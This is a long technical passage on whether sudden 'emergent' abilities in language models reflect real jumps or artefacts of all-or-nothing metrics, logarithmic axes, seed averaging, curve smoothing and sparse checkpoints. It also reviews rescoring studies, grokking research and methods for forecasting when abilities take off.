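Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. Suppose successive models give the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 45%, 49%, 51% and 55%. The usual score is 1 if the right answer has the higher probability and 0 otherwise, so it goes 0, 0, 1, 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between the right answer's probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The score on a whole test jumps this way only if the probability of the right answer passes 50% on many questions at about the same model size.

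### What a score of zero rules out

The table's last column shows a separate problem. A model that gets 85% of steps right solves the whole task about once in 130 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test nearly half the time. When it does, it looks the same on a plot as a model with no ability.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the highest true success rate *r* that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time:

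*(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 3%.*

A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In general, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 questions. One of Wei and colleagues' tasks, on logical arguments, had only 32. On a four-option test that short, a model that guesses every answer will typically score nearly eight percentage points above or below the expected 25%.

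Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, avoids the floor by letting a model try each problem repeatedly until it succeeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes it as having effectively infinite resolution. It requires a lot of computation, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Rescoring the same answers

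Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models then available from OpenAI. With exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On this metric, performance improved steadily with size.

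They also generated more test questions and still scored them by exact match. All four models then scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *pⁿ* predicts. This is better evidence than the change of metric, because the ability became visible in those models without any change to what counts as a correct answer.

But four models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, are very few for judging the shape of a curve. The jump that Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-3's arithmetic was at 13 billion parameters, inside the 26-fold gap between the two largest models. The experiment shows that the smaller models had some ability, but not whether progress was smooth across that gap.

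The team then surveyed published BIG-Bench results, using a score that divides a curve's total rise or fall by the size of its typical step. A series of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 scores 4, while 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 scores 40. High scores appeared on at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, the jumps appeared on four metrics, and over 92% were on either exact match or the standard multiple-choice score.

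The 92% figure fits Schaeffer's explanation, but how strongly it supports that explanation depends on what share of all results used those two metrics. If that share were also 92%, the figure would not support the explanation. The emergence score also exaggerates jumps on small tests. If most small models score exactly zero, the typical step is zero and the emergence score becomes infinite.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. When they switched to the Brier score on the tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

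Finally, the researchers created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One group of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to jump when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but not that it did so in any particular language task.

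Chance could also produce some jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000. Anyone who looks through even that many curves will find some that jump by chance. The team concluded, more narrowly than the paper's title suggests, that the sudden abilities reported so far were probably mirages but that language models could still have real ones.

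### The objection to the logarithmic axis

Gary Smith argued in Mind Matters that a logarithmic size axis can make diminishing returns look explosive, an objection that applies to any metric. Smith used invented curves, so whether the objection explains a published jump depends on the actual model sizes.

Gopher's truthfulness result could reflect a straight-line relationship between model size and score, which would look like a flat stretch followed by a leap on this plot. The 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above chance, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance. If the gain were proportional to size, the smaller model would be only half a point above chance, and it would take about 30,000 questions to distinguish that from guessing on a four-option test.

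A wide gap between model sizes can't explain the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance. Wei still saw the spike on a linear axis, between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are close in size.

Wei defends logarithmic spacing on the grounds that developers scale models by multiples. The spacing also makes smaller models easier to tell apart. On a linear axis running to 137 billion parameters, ten of LaMDA's 13 models would fall in the leftmost 7% of the plot.

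Changing the axis would not have made Gopher's result easier to forecast. Someone who had only the smaller models' results would have seen chance-level scores on either axis, with no trend to extrapolate. Smith's objection can therefore undermine the claim that the improvement was sharp without undermining the claim that it was unpredictable.

### Bends that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit, so exact match does not explain all of them. Wei and colleagues had already tried several such metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer. On three tasks that required written answers, performance still rose sharply at the same model size whichever metric they used.

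This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores that give partial credit don't always change gradually. BLEU rewards matching runs of words, so one wrong word can spoil several matches. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations of one version of ROUGE, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% sharply lowered the score.

The loss is harder to dismiss because it involves no cut-off. It improves early, among small models, which supports the critics. But on arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where scores began to rise sharply. Wei describes the loss curve as slightly smoother for arithmetic, but sees a large kink for phonetic transliteration that breaks the earlier trend.

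Wei and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher probabilities to right and wrong answers alike, so the loss could improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option, and a larger model gives each option 10%. The larger model is ten times as likely to produce the right answer, but its accuracy is still at chance because each wrong answer is just as likely. Accuracy rises only when the model gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

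A fairer continuous score therefore measures only how a model divides its probability among the options. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calculated such a score for 56 models from many developers. The jump on Persian questions became a smooth rise, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still jumped when measured with a continuous score based on probabilities.

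Wu and Lo's arithmetic result seems to contradict Schaeffer's, but their methods differed. Schaeffer's team scored written answers from four related models. Wu and Lo scored multiple-choice answers from 56 models that differed in training data and design as well as size, so a sharp rise across those models could partly reflect which model families include large models.

Replacing compute with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Models with equal loss performed equally well, and on some tasks scores rose above chance only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

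A jump that remains after every change of scale can still be less impressive than it looks. The jump in MMLU scores seemed striking because it might have meant that small models can't answer knowledge questions at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute it instead to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. They also found that otherwise identical training runs could fall into separate groups of successes and failures, even when scored by loss.

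### When the all-or-nothing score is the right one

Against the metric argument, Wei says that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, even if some metrics would give it partial credit. On this view, exact match measures the ability that matters, and a smoother metric is valuable mainly if it helps predict the exact-match score.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, extended the argument on the blog Windows on Theory. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed, and one early mistake can ruin everything after it. In such cases the *pⁿ* rule applies to the task itself as well as to the metric, and the user's results really do jump from 4% to 74%.

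Barak adds that people often can't break a task into predictable steps until someone has solved it. Scoring the digits of a sum separately is easy, but nobody has a list of the steps in an unsolved research problem. A developer might therefore predict a new model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it can do that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

A jump can still be harmful even if it is a product of the metric. If a cyberattack requires 30 successful steps, a defender cares about the probability of completing all 30. This argument doesn't restore the original claim of sharpness, though. If the underlying skill improves gradually, a developer who can measure individual steps may see the jump coming.

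The same arithmetic shows how a jump can happen without a new model. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a developer adds software that detects failures and allows one retry. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and success on the whole task rises from 4% to 74%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a real example of such a jump, in which models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.

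### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo found that reversals like those in Wei's examples, where scores fell over several model sizes before rising, can occur within tasks whose average score is flat.

They ranked each task's questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions, for example, into ten equal groups. As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions tended to rise, fall and then rise again, while performance on the hardest tended to fall and then rise. These trends can cancel, as an invented example with five successive models shows.

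| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40% | 46% | 40% | 56% | 76% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 63% |

Between models 1 and 3, scores on the two halves of the test moved in opposite directions, so someone who sees only the average would conclude that nothing changed.

A model's performance on a question can fall as it learns more about the subject. For example, one physics question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow. Smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%, compared with 29% for the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that the dip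 on easy questions comes from a known pattern in which models of intermediate size fit accidental features of their training data.

The cancellation explains the flat stretch better than the rise. On MMLU and arithmetic, performance on both kinds of question improved quickly past the threshold, so the overall continuous score still jumped. Wu and Lo found opposing trends, to differing degrees, in all six multiple-choice tasks they studied, but they doubt that every emergent task has them.

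Grouping questions by how small models did on them may also exaggerate the pattern. Some questions end up in the hard group partly because the small models had bad luck. Larger models, whose results weren't used in the grouping, will tend to do better on those questions even if they have no more skill.

### Which jumps survive

The critics' objections hold for some tasks and fail for others. The table covers the results that researchers have rescored, plus Gopher's truthfulness result.

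| Result | Does the jump survive? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, written arithmetic | Doubtful | Smaller models score above zero on longer tests, but Schaeffer and colleagues had only four model sizes |
| Many families, multiple-choice arithmetic | Yes | It remains on Wu and Lo's continuous score |
| LaMDA, multiple-choice tasks | No | It disappears on the Brier score |
| Many families, Persian questions | No | The climb is smooth on a continuous score |
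| LaMDA, phonetic transliteration | Yes, as a bend | The loss itself breaks from its trend |
| Many families, MMLU | Yes | It remains on two continuous scores, but may reflect the answer format |
| OpenLLaMA, CommonsenseQA | Yes | It remains on a probability score used by Snell and colleagues |
| Gopher, truthfulness | Unknown | A 43-fold gap in compute hides the shape |

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and inside models during training.

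"Yes" in the table means that, even after researchers remove the all-or-nothing cut-off, the score rises much faster than expected from the trend in smaller models. It doesn't mean a true gap between two neighbouring model sizes.

### Forecasting the take-off

Wei left open whether researchers could predict a large model's loss from small models and then convert it into an exact-match score. One difficulty is that test scores often vary irregularly with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On only 18 of them (39%), improvement was close to linear after a simple transformation. On the others, performance fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was very noisy or rose suddenly.

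Some of the 61% of tasks that failed the straight-line test may still be predictable by other methods, since a regular S-curve would fail that test. The results also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one set of models because they covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in models with a wider range.

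Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that still score at chance level. They fine-tuned small models, giving them extra training on the task itself, and found that scores took off at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved the take-off further. They described each curve as flat and then straight:

*score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,*

where *B* is the chance score, *A* is the slope after the take-off and *E* is the loss at which it begins. By measuring how *E* moves as the amount of fine-tuning data shrinks, they could estimate where it would be for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

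On four benchmarks, the predicted loss at take-off was within 0.1 units of the true value, a difference of about 10% in perplexity. In the best cases, the method worked with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the take-off. That four-fold gap gives useful advance notice, but it is much smaller than the 14-fold step between GPT-3's two largest models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that researchers couldn't yet determine whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast. The best evidence since then comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make the test easier by giving models part of a worked solution, so that even small models get some answers right. Apart from a minimum score, their formula is

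*score = L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),*

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and σ is a standard S-curve. *L* and *A* are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β values come from fitting it to the data. Since compute and help are added together inside the S-curve, extra help has the same effect as extra compute. Small models with help therefore trace the curve that larger models will follow without it. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

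The most detailed trial used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and models trained with 12 different amounts of compute. Without help, models trained with up to 10²² floating-point operations scored near zero. When shown the solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

The most accurate forecasts used a different kind of help, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token of the answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points, using only models with up to a thousandth of its compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. The forecast was too high when the curve was fitted to only the three smallest models, which shows that near-zero scores do little to constrain a forecast. Across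 several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is strong evidence that a score can rise abruptly and still be predictable. A developer who plotted only the unaided results would have seen no trend to extrapolate, even though the same small models contained enough information for a good forecast.

However, the researchers made the forecasts after the large models already existed, and they chose their formula after examining results from models of all sizes. They also needed several training runs for most amounts of compute. When they used only the single run originally available for each amount, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method requires problems with verified worked solutions, which may be hard to find for abilities that no model has yet.

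There is less evidence about false alarms. The main comparison left out cases in which every model scored zero on the original test, because predicting them seemed trivial. But a developer watching for a dangerous ability needs to know how often a method predicts one that never appears. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this in very small models by making some of them unable to learn a skill. In one setting, a warning sign that had worked well elsewhere gave a false alarm in all ten of these models, while a stricter rule that combined two signs gave none.

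## Training runs and the effects of averaging, smoothing and step axes

A training curve follows one model, so gaps between model sizes can't explain a jump in it. Its shape still depends on how researchers space the training steps on the axis, what they include in each average, how much they smooth the curve and how often they test the model. The best-known sudden rise on such a curve is grokking, or late success on unseen problems, as in the earlier modular division example.

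### Grokking and the step axis

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on tables of simple operations. Their main example was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 97, as on a clock. The network saw half of the table and had to fill in the rest. It answered nearly all its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, had little success on the others until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to master them.

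The published plot has a logarithmic step axis. If such an axis runs from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the interval from step *a* to step *b* takes up log(*b/a*) ÷ log(1,000,000) of its width.

| Part of a million-step run | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Steps 1,000 to 100,000 | 10% | 33% |
| Steps 100,000 to 300,000 | 20% | 8% |
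| Steps 300,000 to 1,000,000 | 70% | 9% |

A score that climbs from chance to near perfect between steps 100,000 and 300,000 takes up a fifth of the linear axis but only 8% of the logarithmic one, where the climb looks much steeper. The climb in Power's run fell somewhere between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, a range that fills 90% of the linear axis and 17% of the logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis also makes the wait before the climb look longer. But the delay is real, since the network needed about 100 times as many steps to start solving unseen problems as to learn its training problems.

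Early changes look more gradual on a logarithmic axis. At step *s* of a run of *N* steps, the axis stretches a short interval by a factor of

*N ÷ (s × ln N)*

compared with a linear axis. In a million-step run, this factor is 1 at about step 72,000. Changes before that point look slower than on a linear axis, and changes after it look faster.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, rose from about 50% to above 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, out of 286 billion. That rise takes up 1.4% of a linear axis, so it looks like a vertical line at the left edge. On a logarithmic axis that starts at the first training step (about 2 million tokens), it takes up 29% and looks like a steady climb.

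A linear axis is not a neutral check on suddenness, because it compresses the start of a training run and makes almost any early change look sharp. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that if a change is sharp in raw training steps, this strengthens the case that it isn't a product of logarithmic scaling. They report such a change in a 3.6-million-parameter model, using measures such as average word length, but it occurs early in training, so the linear axis may contribute to its apparent sharpness.

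A plot can suggest grokking even when nothing sudden has happened. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found that in very simple models grokking arises merely because the loss on unseen data (the test loss) decays more slowly than the loss on training data. Suppose the training loss halves every 100 steps and the test loss every 10,000. They fall to 1% of their starting values at about steps 660 and 66,000. Each loses a constant proportion at every step, but on a logarithmic step axis both seem to hold steady and then collapse. The two curves have the same shape, with the test loss falling a hundred times later.

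The training set-up also matters. For the run in their best-known plot, Power and colleagues turned off weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights, to emphasise how late success could come. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic tables where it was first found. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), producing it outside such tables requires starting weights far larger than usual.

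Where the step axis ends can also mislead readers. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen problems fell when training continued long after grokking. A plot that ended before this drop would have made the high accuracy look permanent.

### Gradual progress behind a flat line

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The trained network converts each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. A full turn returns to the starting point, just as a total of 113 wraps around to zero. The network does this at five frequencies, each a different way of winding the numbers around the circle.

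Because the researchers knew the method, they could measure it separately from the rest of the network. To calculate the restricted loss, they deleted all of the output's wave patterns except those at the five frequencies. This loss falls as the circular method develops, even if the rest of the network is still making the answers wrong. To calculate the excluded loss, they deleted only the patterns at those five frequencies and tested the network on its training problems. This loss rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

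| Passes through the training data | Ordinary loss | The two special measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The flat test-loss curve was accurate, because the network did fail on unseen problems for thousands of passes through the training data, but it would have been wrong to infer that the network had stopped learning. The sudden drop was also real. It appeared in the loss, a continuous measure with no pass/fail threshold, and it happened as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the general method the network had learned. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as gradual rather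 than sudden, which is a fair description of the mechanism but not of the network's performance.

These measures don't provide a usable warning. The researchers needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, and they say they can't predict when the drop will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions of the network. The Windows on Theory post describes a similar result for networks learning parity (whether a count is odd or even). The weights on the relevant inputs grew gradually while the error dropped abruptly, but the researchers had to know which inputs were relevant.

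Ordinary language models may learn arithmetic differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that their internal representations of numbers developed smoothly from the start of pretraining. The paper attributes the difference to the constant supply of varied text, which makes memorising a fixed set of examples less useful.

### A bump in the loss

Some sudden changes are large enough to show up in the overall loss of a language model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 models during training. Early on, models of every size with more than one layer had a small bump in the loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster than before.

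In the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, a difference that grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The models also formed induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

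The bump alone would be weak evidence, because whether a curve bends up or down can depend on its axes. The comparison with one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, is stronger evidence because their curves had no bump on the same axes. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, those models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the ability. These results are good evidence that a particular circuit caused the change in small models. For the large models, the researchers had only 15 measurements over time and no removal tests.

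Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, so a model learning arithmetic would barely change the curve. If the answers to sums make up 0.1% of all tokens and the loss on them suddenly falls from 3 to 1, the overall loss falls by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that two runs of a 124-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights had loss curves about 0.011 apart on average. The sudden improvement in arithmetic would therefore move the curve by less than a fifth of the average gap between those two runs.

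### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The ten tasks in the earlier example jumped at regular intervals, so their average was a straight line. Jumps at less regular intervals can produce the smooth power laws that developers use to forecast loss. For example, a model might have 1,024 equally important facts to learn, learn each in a single step, and have 1,024 ÷ √*t* left after step *t*.

| Step | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
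|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts left to learn | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 |

If the loss is proportional to the number of facts the model has yet to learn, it halves whenever the number of steps quadruples. On log–log axes, the loss curve is then a straight line, even though the model learned none of the facts gradually.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this idea in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in their context and fitted each with an S-curve:

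*loss = final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))],*

where *a* is the position on the horizontal axis, τ is the midpoint of the drop, λ is its sharpness and σ is the standard S-curve. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Tokens in books and web pages tended to come early, and those in code late. From the timing of the drops and one typical shape, the researchers could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve.

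The reconstruction worked whether the horizontal axis showed training steps, amount of data or model size. A smooth scaling law for loss is therefore poor evidence that each ability improves smoothly with scale.

Fitting an S-curve gives a midpoint for almost any falling curve, and lining up noisy curves at their midpoints can make the typical drop look sharper than it is. Two other results strengthen the explanation. Loss on the same tokens dropped at about the same time in separate runs with different random starts, which noise would not produce. And when the researchers trained a model on artificial arithmetic with equal numbers of problems at each difficulty level, this mix changed the shape of the average loss curve, which fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law.

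Even the loss on a single token can combine several skills. To get one digit of a sum right, a model has to add two digits and sometimes carry a 1. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that splits each token's loss further, according to the directions in which the model's weights moved:

*change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved),*

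with a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

In a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in one group did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as phrases that rename the noun before them.

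The researchers also reported hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of POLCA's groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They counted a group if its fastest acceleration came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. But even a gradual curve has a point of fastest acceleration, so this figure measures how often learning came late, not how often it was sudden. The evidence for suddenness is in the plotted curves, some of which drop sharply.

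A hidden breakthrough also may not change what the model can do, because a token's loss can fall along one direction while rising along another, leaving its total loss almost the same. For each direction, the researchers discarded the tokens whose loss rose, which in the addition experiment were nearly half of all tokens on average. They measured the small model every 20 steps and acknowledge that this may require too many resources for large models.

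### Averages over training runs

Many researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the data, and plot the average. This works well for the overall loss, because the curves lie close together, but it can be badly misleading for a particular ability.

Zhao and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in random seed can split into successes and failures. They trained networks on long addition, using 200 seeds at each network size. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the mean rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. In a grammar experiment with 80 seeds per setting, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A mean of 70% describes the three-layer models well. The six-layer models would have the same mean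 if 70% of them scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, even though no individual model would score close to 70%.

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 90% |

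A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 10% to 90%, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. The score also has a 39% chance of falling at least once as models get larger. A jump in such a plot reflects a real difference between two models, but it doesn't show that the larger size was necessary for success.

Zhao's results also include a jump that averaging can't explain. No run succeeded at long addition below a minimum depth or width, but some did very well as soon as the networks reached it. The range of possible outcomes widened abruptly at that minimum, even though most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger.

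The split also appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset part of it with 80 different seeds and continued training on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near zero because they hadn't relearned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Resetting part of a trained model is only a substitute for training it from scratch 80 times, which few developers could afford.

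Runs that all succeed can still jump at different times. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking set-ups with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean, and at most 18%. If every run jumped in a single step, at step 100,000 on average, a standard deviation of 8% would make the mean curve take about 20,000 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, and 18% would make it take about 46,000. Aligning the curves at the point where each reaches 50% before averaging them would preserve the jump.

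Drawing runs individually is another solution. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) shows each run as a thin line and the median as a thick one, but the plotted runs were not typical. In one task, 177 of 1,000 runs reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems, and 105 met all the entry criteria, which included a long plateau followed by a concentrated rise. The plot shows the first 30 of those 105. This selection was reasonable for a study of grokking, but the plot can't show how common sudden learning is.

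Luck matters most when a set-up is near the boundary between success and failure. In *Convergent Evolution*, networks trained on three-digit addition by a common method grokked with one seed but not another. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that even harmless rounding differences could decide the outcome in a network of 12,000 parameters. It recommends reporting success rates over many seeds and treating a single dramatic run as a hypothesis. Whether rounding matters as much in large models is unknown.

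### Smoothing, restarts and record-keeping

Raw loss varies from one step to the next, so most published curves are smoothed. *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a common method, the exponential moving average:

*Sₜ = α × yₜ + (1 − α) × Sₜ₋₁,*

where *y* is the raw value, *S* is the smoothed one and α is the weight given to the newest value. The table compares it with two methods that use the 100 steps on either side of each point. The raw loss either drops by 1 and stays there, or rises by 1 for a single step.

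| Smoothing method | Lasting drop of 1 | One-step spike of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 201 steps | Becomes a 201-step slope that starts 100 steps too early | Shrinks to 0.005 |
| Exponential average, α = 0.01 | Takes about 220 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete | Shrinks to 0.01 |
| Median of 201 steps | Stays sharp and in the right place | Disappears |

A median is therefore good for finding lasting drops but bad for finding spikes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, plots a 201-step median in colour over the raw loss in grey. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) states the width of its smoothing filter, explains the reason for it and shows the raw curves alongside.

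Some plotting code discards most of the data before smoothing. The code printed in *AdamNX* (2025) keeps one of every 156 steps and then applies an exponential average with α = ⅓. A one-step spike has a 1 in 156 chance of being kept, and if kept, it would appear at a third of its height. The averaging would spread a sudden lasting drop over roughly 850 steps.

The variation that smoothing removes can be useful. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested warning rules for loss spikes in networks learning modular addition. One rule used the roughness of the curve, meaning its step-to-step fluctuation relative to its overall variation. It gave advance warning of every spike in runs not used to set its threshold. Heavy smoothing would have removed that signal. The paper plots the range of the loss between checks as well as the mean, which keeps short spikes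 visible.

Restarts can remove jumps from a loss curve. When a run goes wrong, engineers may return to an earlier saved version of the model and continue from there. The loss curve in *K2-V2* (2025) leaves out the stretches that restarts discarded, although a separate histogram includes their spikes. In its loss comparison, *K2-Horizon* likewise plots only the stretches that were kept, and it counts the discarded spikes in a table. A reader who looked only at the curves would think training went more smoothly than it did.

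Other jumps come from the data or the software. *K2-Horizon* warns that loss levels in its two training phases aren't directly comparable because the phases used different data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a noticeable drop in a curve that tracked how evenly the model spread work among its parts. The drop appeared after the developers moved to a different computer cluster, and it came from the way the software kept a running average. The model's behaviour had not changed, and no choice of axis or smoothing would have revealed the cause.

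### Gaps between checkpoints

Testing a model at every training step usually takes too much compute, so researchers test saved versions, called checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 checkpoints of a Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps. Twelve came from the first 1,000 steps, and from step 3,000 onward the checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart.

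Suppose the model learned a skill within 100 steps between two of the later checkpoints. A line joining the two scores would make the learning appear to take 10,000 steps. On a linear axis, that line would span 7% of the width regardless of when the learning occurred. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it would span 12% of the width between steps 3,000 and 13,000 but only 0.6% between steps 133,000 and 143,000, so the same rapid change could look gradual or sudden depending on when it occurred.

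Uneven gaps between checkpoints cause the same problem as uneven gaps between model releases. If a plot spaced these checkpoints evenly, steady progress would show a false trend break at step 3,000, where the gaps grow from 2,000 steps to 10,000. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used checkpoints that were dense early in training and sparse later to find turning points in a model's grasp of grammar. Later turning points are harder to date precisely in such a study because the checkpoints around them are further apart.

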